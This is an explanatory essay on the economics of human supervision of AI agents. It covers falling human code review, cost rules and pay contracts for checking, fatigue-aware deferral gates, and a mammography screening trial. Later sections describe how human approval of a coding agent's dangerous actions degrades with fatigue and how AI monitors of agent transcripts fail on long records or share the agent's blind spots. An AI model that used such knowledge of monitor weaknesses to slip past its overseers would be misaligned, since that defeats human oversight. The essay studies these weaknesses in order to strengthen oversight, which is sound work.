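In most software companies, a developer submits each change to the code as a pull request, which colleagues can review before it becomes part of the product. Agents have greatly increased the number of these requests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026 through records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked staff to use AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year, and they reached that target in about ten months.

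By the end of the study, the company was handling 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 with 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by an AI program rose from about 19% to 84%.

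The percentages don't show how differently the numbers of reviewed and unreviewed changes grew. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. The number that no person had reviewed rose from 11 to about 99, while the number with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65. There were also 1.5 times as many reviewers by the end, so each commented on about as many pull requests as before, on average. He et al. found the same pattern for individual reviewers. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without a comment roughly doubled.

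Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of attention and to have approved the extra work with less scrutiny. An approval without a comment, like a granted prompt, does not prove that nobody read the code, because good code may need no comment. But it is unlikely that nearly all the additional work needed none.

Reviewers were no more lenient with AI's work than with people's. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those with the company's label for AI-written code were about as likely to get a human review as the others. The labeled pull requests also drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to completion. The decline in human review affected the company's code in general.

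Many software projects did little formal review even before this growth. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) examined pull requests on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, and found that 75.3% of those by people and 58.2% of those by agents had no explicit review. At least in mid-2025, agents' pull requests were reviewed more often, partly because automated reviewers looked at more of them.

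The lighter review at the company did no visible damage. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo changes that turn out to be faulty, fell slightly. Authors were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The automated reviews may have caught what people no longer looked for, or the human reviews may never have caught many serious faults. He et al. claim only that there was no sudden drop in quality, because their measures miss faults that take months to appear and code that becomes harder to maintain. A revert also requires somebody to notice the fault, and people were reading a smaller share of the code.

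## What supervision costs and when it pays

The software company that let more changes through without human review may have been careless, or it may have stopped paying for checks that found little. To tell which, a firm has to compare the cost of a check with the loss it prevents. Checking an item pays if

p × h × L > c

where p is the chance that the item contains an error, h is the hit rate, L is the loss that catching the error averts, and c is the cost of a careful check.

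Suppose the clerk earns £15 an hour and takes two minutes to compare an invoice with its purchase order, so each check costs 50p. She catches 80% of the errors, and each one she misses costs the firm £100. Her agent gets 10 of the 250 invoices wrong, or 4%, so a 50p check prevents £3.20 of losses on average.

Fatigue lowers h and raises c. By late afternoon she might catch only half of the errors and take three minutes over each invoice, because she has to reread lines. These figures are invented.

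| | Alert | Tired |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 80% | 50% |
| Cost of one check | 50p | 75p |
| Net value of a check if 4% of invoices are wrong | £2.70 | £1.25 |
| Net value of a check if 1% are wrong | 30p | −25p |
| Error rate at which checking breaks even | 0.6% | 1.5% |

Checking the present agent's work is worth the clerk's pay even when she is tired. If the agent got 1% of invoices wrong, her checks would still save money in the morning but would lose money by the afternoon. Checking all 250 invoices would take her more than eight hours even at her morning pace, so the checking itself would tire her.

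False alarms add to c. If the clerk wrongly objects to 5% of invoices and each objection takes ten minutes to sort out, an average check costs about 62p, and checking breaks even at an error rate of 0.8% if she is alert. L is the loss that a check averts, not the size of the payment. If the wrong supplier would return the money anyway, L is only the cost of getting it back.

If an automated check runs first, h should be the share of the remaining errors that the clerk catches. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused only about 5% of the dangerous commands that the automated check had let through. At that rate, one invoice in ten would have to be wrong for a 50p check to pay for itself. A clerk who knows her suppliers should do much better than hired testers, but her manager would need to measure that.

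### How long to spend on each check

Under the basic rule, the clerk either checks or doesn't, but she can also choose how long to look. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search. If an error is present, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/k), where k is the average time it takes to find. The longer she looks without finding an error, the less likely she is to find one in the next minute, so at some point she should stop.

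A missed error costs D minutes of someone's time later, and one she finds costs R minutes to repair. Checking is then worthwhile only if the error rate p is above

p* = k / (D − R)

and the best time to spend is k × ln(p / p*) minutes. In Lijo's example, k is 5 minutes, R is 10 and D is 600, which makes p* about 0.85%. If 4% of items are wrong, the worker should spend about 7.8 minutes on each. If only 2% are wrong, she should spend 4.3 minutes.

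In both cases, errors get through at the same rate, 0.85%. A better AI lets a sensible worker check faster, but her finished work contains as many errors as before until p falls below p*. Below that threshold she should stop checking, and any further improvement in the AI reduces errors directly.

In this model, fatigue increases k. If a tired worker takes twice as long to find an error, p* doubles to 1.7%. With 4% of items wrong, she does best to spend 8.6 minutes on each, and even then twice as many errors get through as when she is rested.

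Workers also lose time when they misjudge how often the AI errs. If the true error rate is above 8.5%, a worker who underestimates it tenfold spends about 12 fewer minutes on each item, but she loses 33.5 minutes per item once the later consequences of the extra errors are included. A worker who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only about 7 minutes. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) likewise argues that workers' misperception of AI helps determine whether a better system improves the joint result. In Lijo's example, a clerk who misses half of the errors, and so thinks the error rate is half what it is, would lose about a minute and a half per item.

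Before she stops checking, she needs evidence that the error rate is below p*. In this example, she needs 352 checks in a row without finding an error to be 95% confident that it is. This assumes she catches every error. If she caught only half of them, she would need about twice as many checks.

Lijo tested over-trust in an AI reviewer that checked short briefs, each containing nine figures, against company filings. When told that the AI writing the briefs erred one-tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none with the true rate. An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, so in this case the understated error rate was enough to produce careless work.

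### What supervision costs in practice

Checking also limits how much time an agent can save. The clerk takes five minutes to post an invoice by hand. If she still spends two minutes checking each one, she can work at most 2.5 times as fast, however quick or accurate the agent is.

Lijo applies the same reasoning to GDPval, OpenAI's collection of tasks from professional jobs. OpenAI said in its announcement that leading models could do these tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. The GDPval paper counted the time an expert needs to review every output and redo the failures, and found that GPT-5 made experts only 1.12 to 1.39 times as fast. Newer models should fail less often, but Lijo calculates that if review took as long as it did for GPT-5, even a perfect model would make the expert only 3.6 times as fast.

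Figures for the running cost of supervision are scarce. The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* reports that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's AI customer-service agent. Tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, made up 20% to 25%. The article is an opinion piece by an executive at MongoDB, a database company. It credits the figures to McKinsey without naming a report, and they describe only one kind of agent. If they are roughly right, halving the price of tokens would reduce the agent's variable costs by about 11%, while halving the cost of oversight would reduce them by about 36%.

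### The contracting paradox

So far c has been the cost of the clerk's effort. The firm may have to pay far more than that, because it usually can't see whether she has checked an invoice or just clicked "approve". In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School called the resulting problem the human-AI contracting paradox. As AI becomes more reliable, motivating people to supervise it becomes more expensive.

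A simplified version shows why. Suppose the clerk catches every error when she checks, and the firm pays her a sum w for each item that turns out to be right. If she checks, she earns w and bears the effort c. If she doesn't, the item is still right with probability 1 − p. She will therefore check only if

w − c ≥ (1 − p) × w, which means w ≥ c / p

Suppose checking an item takes effort that a supervisor values at £1, an error loses the firm £10,000, and 0.5% of items contain errors. Each check averts an expected loss of £50, so it is clearly worth doing. But if the firm pays her only for items that turn out to be correct, it would have to pay £200 per item to make checking worthwhile for her, because she would be paid for 99.5% of items without checking any.

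Checking is efficient when p × L is greater than c, which here means an error rate p above 0.01%. Under this contract, it is profitable for the firm only when p × L is greater than c / p, which means p must be above √(c / L), or 1%. At error rates between 0.01% and 1%, checking would create more value than it costs, but the firm is better off without it.

This can make a worse agent more attractive. If the agent's error rate is 2%, the firm pays the clerk £50 per item and no errors get through, but at 1% it either pays her £100 per item or accepts an expected loss of £100. Wharton's summary of Bastani and Cachon's research lists choosing less reliable AI as one possible response. Firms may also delay adoption, or rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures.

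Fatigue makes the contract even more expensive. If the clerk catches only a share h of the errors, the payment must be at least c / (p × h). At an error rate of 0.5%, if a tired clerk catches half the errors and each check takes £1.50 worth of effort, she would require £600 per item. Hiring her would be profitable only if the agent got more than about 2.4% of items wrong.

### Cheaper ways to pay

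The £200 is so high partly because the firm can reward the clerk but can't fine her. If it could fine her £200 for each error that got through, she would check, and the firm would have to cover only her £1 of effort. Few employees would accept such a fine, particularly when they might miss an error despite checking carefully.

The firm could also offer one bonus for the whole batch, paid if all 250 invoices are right, and nothing otherwise. At an error rate of 0.5%, an unchecked batch has about a 29% chance of being perfect. A bonus of £350 would then be enough to make checking worthwhile for her, or £1.40 an invoice instead of £200. She would have to trust the firm to pay, and the firm would have to wait until any errors came to light.

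The batch bonus only postpones the problem. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that any payment based only on the accuracy of the finished work, including random spot checks and payments for agreeing with other workers, must rise without limit as the AI's error rate, p, approaches zero. If pay is proportional to the number of correct items, it must grow at least as fast as 1/p, so a tenfold fall in errors raises the minimum tenfold. For more complicated schemes, the proven minimum grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. For a risk-neutral worker, it rises by half when the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%.

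The obvious solution seems to be to pay the clerk for each error she catches. At an error rate of 0.5%, she would need £200 per error but would catch only one in every 200 items, so the firm would pay an average of £1 per item.

This could still fail in several ways. She might go through hundreds of invoices without earning anything and stop believing the work is worthwhile. If the firm doesn't verify her objections, she can simply flag everything. Because she would be paid for finding errors, she would have little reason to report the flaw that causes them, and might even give the agent vague instructions. The firm would also have to raise the bonus each time the agent improved, but she may be the only person who knows how often it errs. Yin and colleagues propose paying instead for detecting seeded errors, whose frequency the firm controls.

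All these contracts are designed as if missing an error were a choice. The data-entry workers in Brown and colleagues' study were paid only for correct fields, but their error rate still rose during the day. A bonus may persuade the clerk to open the purchase order at four in the afternoon, but it can't ensure she notices the wrong letter.

### Do people respond to the incentives?

Some evidence supports the claim that people make less effort when the AI is probably right. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study also spent less time on applications when they had a better AI. Neither experiment shows that people calculate the odds as the contracting model assumes, since participants may simply have trusted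 the AI.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, tested whether changing how people are paid could make them rely less on AI. They begin with a person who can either accept the AI's answer or work out her own. Suppose a correct answer earns 6p, a wrong one earns nothing, and the effort of thinking feels like losing 1p. She should then accept the AI's answer even if her own would be up to about 17 percentage points more likely to be right, because the effort offsets a sixth of the reward.

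In the experiment, 180 people classified 30 distorted images with an AI's help. One group earned 6p for each correct answer. Another earned 3p, plus a 3p bonus for each image they classified correctly themselves. A third also earned 3p, but could get a 6p bonus only on images where the AI was not expected to do better than a person. The maximum pay was £1.80 in every group.

The targeted bonus reduced overreliance on the AI and improved results. The fixed bonus encouraged people to sacrifice accuracy for the extra money. Incentives therefore seem to matter, but a firm can easily reward the wrong thing. The task had a five-minute limit, so the experiment doesn't show whether a targeted bonus would still work after several hours. The AI in the experiment also often made mistakes on images people found easy, whereas the clerk's agent makes few mistakes and gives no warning of them.

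### Why AI can make careful work more expensive

Agency costs are what a firm loses because it can't observe or control how a worker does the job. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, argue that AI can raise these costs even when it makes every worker more productive. Their key assumption is that AI saves more effort on an acceptable job than on a careful one.

Suppose careful work always produces a result worth £100 to the firm. Careless work produces the same result 80% of the time and otherwise produces nothing. Without AI, the worker's effort costs her £10 if she is careful and £6 if she is careless. With AI, these costs fall to £9 and £2. The firm sees only the result, and the worker has no better job to go to. The figures below are invented and follow from the model.

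| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pay needed for careful work | £20 | £35 |
| Firm's profit if it pays for careful work | £80 | £65 |
| Firm's profit if it accepts careless work | £74 | £78 |
| The firm's choice | Careful work | Careless work |
| Worker's pay minus the cost of her effort | £10 | £0 |

Careful work has become easier, but careless work has become easier by a wider margin, so the firm has to pay more to get careful work. It therefore redesigns the job around careless work at low pay. In this example the worker loses £10 and the firm's profit falls from £80 to £78. The firm might prefer to do without AI, but Fahn and colleagues show that workers may adopt it on their own even when this harms both sides.

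Pay can rise instead. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, also find that better AI makes it easier for workers to succeed without trying. In their model, this raises the extra pay firms must offer to keep workers honest, and AI can increase both that pay and the demand for workers. The two models differ partly in whether firms still want careful work when it costs more.

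Both are theories, and how they apply to the clerk depends on which effort the technology saves. If the agent posts the entry and leaves her to find the purchase order, clicking "approve" becomes almost effortless while a proper check takes as long as before. If the screen puts the two supplier names side by side, the proper check becomes easier too, and motivating her costs the firm less. Cachon similarly says in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that anything that makes inspection faster or easier will improve results.

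A firm could also motivate people by giving them authority. In Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI*, the economist Susan Athey suggests that letting a person decide may sometimes be best, even if the AI would decide better, because having the final say encourages the person to pay attention. A clerk who can stop a payment may take more care than one who can only raise objections for someone else to decide, though Athey's argument is also theoretical.

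### Do it, delegate it, or delegate and verify

The clerk can also avoid supervising the AI by posting the invoices herself. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI and accept the result, or delegate it and verify the result. She chooses the option that is best for herself, weighing the chance of success against her effort. Her employer has its own view of how much an error matters.

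In a simple version, the clerk posts 99% of invoices correctly by hand, taking five minutes for each. The agent posts 96% correctly and takes none of her time. When she is alert, she can check an invoice in two minutes, and she catches 80% of the agent's errors and redoes those invoices by hand. This lowers the error rate to 0.8%, compared with 1% when she works alone, and takes less than half the time.

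Verifying is worth her time only if each error would leave her with more than about 68 minutes of apologies and corrections. Otherwise, she does better to accept everything. The firm loses £100 per error, which is more than six hours of her pay, so it would want her to verify in either case.

When she is tired, and verification takes three minutes and catches half of the errors, verifying is worthwhile only if an error would take at least 157 minutes of her time. If it would take more than about 186 minutes, she is better off posting the invoices by hand, provided tiredness hasn't made her worse at that too. Fatigue therefore leaves only a narrow range in which delegating and verifying is her best choice.

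If she loses 100 minutes to each error, she verifies the work when she is alert and accepts everything unchecked when she is tired. She switches about halfway between the two states, where her error rate jumps from about 1.4% to 4% with only a slight increase in fatigue. The jump is this sharp because the example allows only one kind of check. In the full model she can choose how hard to check, but she still delegates either all of her work or none of it, because the benefit of delegating is proportional to the share she delegates.

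Huang and colleagues conclude that AI will help workers who are good at verification and can make other workers less valuable to their employers, even if nobody misjudges the AI. In some cases, a better AI or better verification skills also lead people to delegate more than their employer would want. Real supervisors are probably less consistent than this. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed often did only a partial check, such as reading the agent's summary. Such shortcuts may make it hard to notice when verification has effectively stopped.

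### When verification becomes the scarce input

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) extend the problem to the whole economy in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They argue that the cost of automating a task is falling exponentially as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, while the cost of verifying the result is falling much more slowly because it depends on human time and experience. Agents will therefore be able to do more and more work that is too expensive to check, and human verification will become the main limit on how much useful work they produce.

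The model divides work into four zones according to these two costs. The examples in the table are only illustrations.

| | People can afford to verify it | People cannot afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone: posting invoices that have purchase orders | Runaway Risk Zone: planning a pension fund's investments for 30 years |
| Hard to automate | Human Artisan Zone: repairing a leaking roof | Pure Tacit Zone: judging whether a new business partner is honest |

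Catalini and colleagues think this explains why chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code were among the first AI products to spread widely. People could judge the output in seconds. Longer tasks are harder to judge, and competition encourages firms to use the results anyway, which moves more work into the Runaway Risk Zone. Fewer people may also be able to check such work as junior work disappears.

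The argument depends on verification staying expensive. For some tasks it has already become much cheaper. At Anthropic, for example, automated checks leave people only about 50 cases a week. Catalini and colleagues reply that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because the two may share blind spots. In Anthropic's experiment, what the automated check missed overlapped only slightly with what human testers missed, but two AI models might share more blind spots than a model and a person do.

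They also assume that the need for verification will grow in proportion to the work agents do. In Lijo's model, the best checking time per item falls from 7.8 minutes to about 50 seconds when the error rate drops from 4% to 1%. The same person could then check about nine times as many items, but errors would still get through at the same rate per item, so about nine times as many would get through in total. Whether verification becomes scarce therefore depends on whether agents improve faster than firms increase agents' workload, and on how reliably people can tell that an agent has improved.

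The theory is more convincing about who pays for the errors. A firm applying the basic rule will naturally count only its own losses in L. If the clerk's agent pays the wrong supplier, the firm loses the money and has a reason to check. If the agent sends a supplier's bank details to a stranger, much of the loss falls on the supplier. With a 1% chance of such an error, an 80% hit rate and a check that costs 50p, a firm that bears £50 of a £5,000 loss would save 10p by not checking, even though the check would avert an expected total loss of £40.

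## Choosing which steps a person should see

The cost rule applies to each invoice separately, and some invoices are far more likely to be wrong than others. The agent will rarely pick the wrong firm when a supplier's name resembles no other on the books. The clerk's two minutes are much better spent on an invoice from one of two suppliers whose names differ by a letter. Her manager could let most of the agent's work through and rely on escalation, in which the machine passes a step or case to a person, for the rest. He would then need a way to choose which cases to escalate before anyone knows which are wrong.

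### Learning to defer

Computer scientists call one approach to this problem learning to defer. A program called a gate looks at each case and decides whether the machine or a person should judge it. Developers train the gate on past cases with known answers, so that it makes this quantity as small as possible:

average of [g × (1 if the machine is wrong) + (1 − g) × (1 if the person is wrong)]

where g is the probability that the gate leaves the case to the machine. In effect, the gate learns to send each case to whichever of the two is less likely to get it wrong.

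Suppose the agent picks the right supplier for 99.5% of ordinary invoices but only 85% of those with a lookalike name, while the clerk gets 99% and 97% right. The gate should send her only the lookalikes. If her accuracy on lookalikes falls to 80% by late afternoon, the gate should leave those to the agent too. A standard gate would keep sending them to her because it treats her accuracy as fixed.

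In this arrangement the person also judges the case herself instead of approving the machine's answer. For example, a clerk who receives an invoice with an empty supplier field can't just click to agree.

### A gate that allows for fatigue

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, built a gate that takes account of how many cases the person has already judged. They assume that her accuracy, w, first rises as she warms up and then declines along an S-shaped curve. After n cases it is

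warm-up: w = w_start + (w_peak − w_start) × (n / n_peak)²

decline: w = w_low + (w_peak − w_low) / (1 + e^(k(n − n_mid)))

where n_peak is the number of cases at which she is at her best, n_mid is the middle of the decline, and k sets how steep the decline is. One of their example curves, applied to a session of 100 cases, starts at 90% accuracy and reaches 100% after five cases. It then falls to about 85% by the 38th case and 73% by the 60th, and levels off at 70%.

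Only the cases she judges count towards n, so each case the gate sends her lowers her accuracy on later ones. The gate therefore has to send her the cases where she will help most. It learns to do this over many simulated sessions, earning a point for each correct final answer. The designer also sets lower and upper limits on the share of cases she judges, say 55% and 65%, and the gate loses points when the average share falls outside them.

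The researchers tested the gate on four sets of images, including photographs of everyday objects and slides of colon tissue. They varied the person's share of the work from all of it to none and averaged the accuracy over that range. The new gate beat the best older method by 0.9 to 3 percentage points. On the photographs of everyday objects, its advantage was 0.8 points when the simulated reviewer hardly tired, 3.8 when she tired normally and 5 when she tired fast. When she hardly tired, dividing the work between her and the AI was no better than giving all of it to one of them.

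Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that no people took part in these tests. Their simulated reviewer is as likely to get an easy image wrong as a hard one, and it doesn't recover until the next session, whereas Mackworth's observers recovered after a half-hour break. Their gate still did best when they used a curve from a 1997 study of mammogram readers, whose rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. But the readers in the CO-OPS trial got better at telling cancer from non-cancer as a batch went on, so a gate that assumed a decline would have given them fewer cases as they improved.

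### Why more escalation can catch fewer errors

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, applies the same idea to a person who approves or rejects a coding agent's actions. The chance that she catches a dangerous action on her nth review is

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − 25))

She is perfect for 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points with each further review until she reaches 20% at the 65th.

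Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, ten of them dangerous and evenly spread. The table shows what she would catch.

| Steps she sees | Dangerous steps among them | Her average reliability | Dangerous steps caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 10 | 56% | 5.6 |
| 40 chosen by a good automated check | 9 | 94% | 8.5 |
| 40 chosen at random | 4 | 94% | 3.8 |

Seeing fewer steps helps her only if the check is good at choosing them. With 40 steps, the check has to include at least six of the ten dangerous ones for her to catch as many as she would by looking at every step. If the check is no better than chance, she will catch more by seeing more steps, however tired she gets.

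The order matters too. If she could review all 100 steps with the same 40 first, she would catch about 8.8, slightly more than by stopping after 40. The clerk can do this with finished invoices by starting with the riskiest. When she approves steps live, she has to take them in the agent's order, and each harmless prompt tires her before the next dangerous one.

Turan ran the model on 125 actions, such as deleting files or installing software, with risk scores from fixed rules and an AI model. About two thirds of the actions were dangerous, far more than in a normal day's work. For a reviewer who stayed perfect for 25 reviews, the best policy escalated 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when the reviewer saw everything. For a reviewer who stayed perfect for 50 reviews, the best policy escalated 72% of the actions and let 22% of the dangerous ones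 through, compared with 39% when the reviewer saw everything.

The curve is assumed rather than measured in people, and the conclusion depends on how steep it is. If her reliability never fell below 90%, she would catch about 9.3 of the ten dangerous steps by seeing every step and 8.7 by seeing only the well-chosen 40. Assuming that she starts out perfect is also very generous, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

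Turan restricts the argument to decisions with no clear right answer. Three AI models playing reviewers with different attitudes agreed only moderately on which of the 125 actions were risky. One rated 87 safe and another only 45. For work with a right answer, Turan recommends measuring the accuracy of both the machine and the person, and using whichever is more accurate. An invoice has a right supplier, but the clerk's accuracy may change during the day, so a single measurement might not show whether the clerk or the machine is the better choice.

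### Sorting mammograms in Sweden

The best evidence from real work comes from breast cancer screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection*, a study of the German programme, describes the work as repetitive, with hundreds of images to read each week, most showing no sign of cancer. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each woman's scan. The MASAI trial, which randomly assigned almost 106,000 women there in 2021 and 2022, tested whether AI could show which scans needed the second reader.

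In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, an AI system gave each scan in one group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the system also marked suspicious spots on scans that scored 8 or more. In the other group, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

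*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, those diagnosed after a clear scan and before the next screening or within two years.

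| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists using AI did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with no significant rise in false alarms. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the final result as "Fewer missed cancer cases", which claims too much. There were 82 interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings) with AI and 93 without, a difference that could easily be chance. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI would not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%, and it did.

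Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have harmed anyone. Lång and colleagues raised this last concern about cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue, though Hernström and colleagues found that about half of the extra cancers of this type were the more aggressive kind.

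Even so, the radiologists did only slightly more than half as much reading, with no sign of harm. The trial did not measure fatigue, and the AI also pointed out where to look, so the trial cannot show that they did better because they were less tired. Sorting may also have helped by making cancer more common in some of what they read. In the first 80,000 women, about one scan in 160 in the AI group led to a cancer diagnosis. The rate was one in 14 among scans that scored 10, and more than one in four among the 490 with the highest scores. People miss fewer targets when targets are common. Lång and colleagues showed readers the scores partly for this reason, hoping they would become more suspicious of high-risk scans and less suspicious of the rest.

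The trial took place at one centre with mostly experienced radiologists. Other ways of using AI may also work. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes a trial in which AI replaced one of the two radiologists and detection was no worse. The review advises against pooling such trials because they addressed different questions.

### Automating the cases where the AI is confident

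In MASAI, a radiologist still read every scan. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky asked when it is better to leave a person out. In their fact-checking experiment, people judged whether statements were true, and an AI gave the probability x that each one was true. If the AI decides alone, it is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger, provided its probabilities are accurate. The researchers measured V(x), how often people were right when they saw x. The best policy is to automate a case when the AI's chance of being right on it is higher than V(x), and to give it to a person otherwise.

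Suppose the AI is 95% sure a statement is true, and people who see its prediction are right 88% of the time. Letting the AI decide such cases would avoid seven errors in every 100. If the AI is only 55% sure and people are right 70% of the time, a person should decide. The 88% and 70% are invented, but the experiment found the same pattern. People who saw a confident prediction from the AI did worse than the AI alone, mainly because they trusted their own judgement too much.

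Once the AI handled the cases it was confident about, showing people its prediction on the rest made almost no difference. Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in an earlier experiment, where the best design gave most cases to either people or AI alone, and few to people with AI help. This suggests that the clerk should look up the supplier herself on the invoices she receives, and that her manager loses little by hiding the agent's guess.

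The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. The August 2026 version of the paper estimates what would change with GPT-5.6 Sol. The best policy would send a much smaller but still substantial share of statements to people, and its combined accuracy would be only negligibly higher than if the AI decided everything. That estimate assumes people judge a statement equally well regardless of what else they have to judge. But a person who receives only the uncertain cases gets one hard statement after another, which may tire her faster than a mixture would. The method also counts all errors equally, whereas the clerk's manager should require more confidence before automating a £90,000 payment than a £90 one.

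### When the sorting fails

Under all these arrangements, a person never sees the errors that the sorting fails to send to them. Even an agent with accurate probabilities is wrong in 1% of the cases where it is 99% sure. If it is that sure of 200 of the 250 invoices, it will be wrong on about two of them, and the clerk won't see either.

Among the first 80,000 women in MASAI, radiologists found six cancers in the 30,464 scans that scored 1 to 7. Leaving those scans to the AI would have cut the readings in the AI group by another two thirds, but it would have missed those six of the 244 cancers that screening found. At 50 scans an hour, the rate Lång and colleagues assume, radiologists spent about 100 hours on low-scoring scans for each cancer they found there. A hospital might reasonably decide that finding these cancers is worth the money. Radiologists may also have missed some cancers in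 these scans, because they may look less carefully when they know a scan has a low score.

An automated check is bad at choosing which steps a person should see if it tends to make the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose the agent makes ten errors and the check generally catches 90% of errors, so one should get through. If four of the ten are misread supplier names and the check, built on the same AI model, misreads them in the same way, all four get through. The check catches 90% of the other six, so on average 4.6 errors get through instead of one. The manager would not discover this by testing the check on errors he had made up, since those would not include the shared misreadings.

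Using a different AI model for the check may help, but giving the check different information is probably safer. An ordinary program that compares the bank account on the invoice with the one in the supplier register would catch a lookalike name, because the two firms have different accounts, unless the register were also wrong.

A check can also get worse as the record it reads gets longer. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven AI monitors on records of an agent's work that ranged from 2 to 64 turns. Two of the monitors were nearly perfect on short records but barely better than chance on long ones, and their results on short records did not predict the drop. When the record lacked the information to tell good sessions from bad ones, the monitors performed at chance at every length. A manager therefore has to test a check on records as long as the ones it will read in use.

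He could instead divide the agent's 1,000 steps into 250 short records, one for each invoice. The check would then cover only four steps at a time, but it could no longer detect that the agent had paid the same bill twice. He would need a separate program to search the whole ledger for duplicates.

### Auditing what nobody saw

The only direct way to learn what the sorting misses is to review a random sample of the work it let through. If the clerk audits only the invoices that the check rated slightly suspicious, she will not find the errors in those it rated normal.

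Suppose that over three months the agent posts 5,000 invoices, and the check sends 500 of them to the clerk, who finds 60 errors. She also audits a random 300 of the other 4,500 and finds two errors. That rate, 0.67%, implies about 30 errors among the 4,500, so the check caught about 60 errors out of 90. Without the audit, the manager would know of only the 60 errors and might conclude that the check was catching nearly all of them.

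The estimate is rough because it rests on only two errors. The number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 108, so the check may have caught as many as 94% of the errors or as few as 36%. Even if the clerk finds nothing wrong in 300 invoices, up to 1% of the rest could still be wrong, or more if she overlooks some errors. The audit is also a tedious search for rare errors, which people do badly, though 300 invoices in three months is only about five each working day.

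Some errors come to light without an audit. The MASAI researchers could count the cancers that screening had missed because the women who had them later became patients. An unpaid supplier will complain, but one paid twice may keep quiet, so the manager can't rely on complaints to reveal both kinds of error. He also can't audit just once. Lång and colleagues warn that developers keep updating such AI systems, and that anyone who uses one in screening needs to keep monitoring its performance.

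An audit finds errors only after they have happened. This is acceptable for a payment the firm can recover, but not for a deleted archive or bank details sent to a stranger. The manager can require a person to approve steps that can't be undone, whatever their risk score. This rule has to cover few enough steps that that person still reads each one.

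## Ways to keep a human supervisor effective

Even if the manager sends the clerk only the invoices most likely to be wrong, the clerk still has to notice the errors. Airports have faced this problem for decades, because their screeners spend hours searching X-ray images of bags for weapons that almost never appear. An office could copy several of the methods airports have tried for keeping screeners attentive.

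### Limits on continuous watching

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), airport screeners should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then spend at least ten minutes away from them. The limit applies only when images arrive without interruption. Screeners can spend the ten minutes on other work, such as searching bags by hand or directing passengers. The regulation is still in use, and the European Commission (2026) published an amendment to it in March.

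The 20-minute limit probably came from laboratory studies of vigilance rather than research on baggage screening. Buser (2023) gives this origin in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, but cites only an airport security expert for it. Buser and colleagues therefore tested the limit on screeners.

In the laboratory study *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (2020), 71 professional screeners inspected images of bags for an hour. Some took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes, and others worked straight through. Neither group got worse at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones, but the screeners without breaks reported more distress. At least one bag in eight contained a threat, far more than at an airport, so the study was a fairly easy test of attention.

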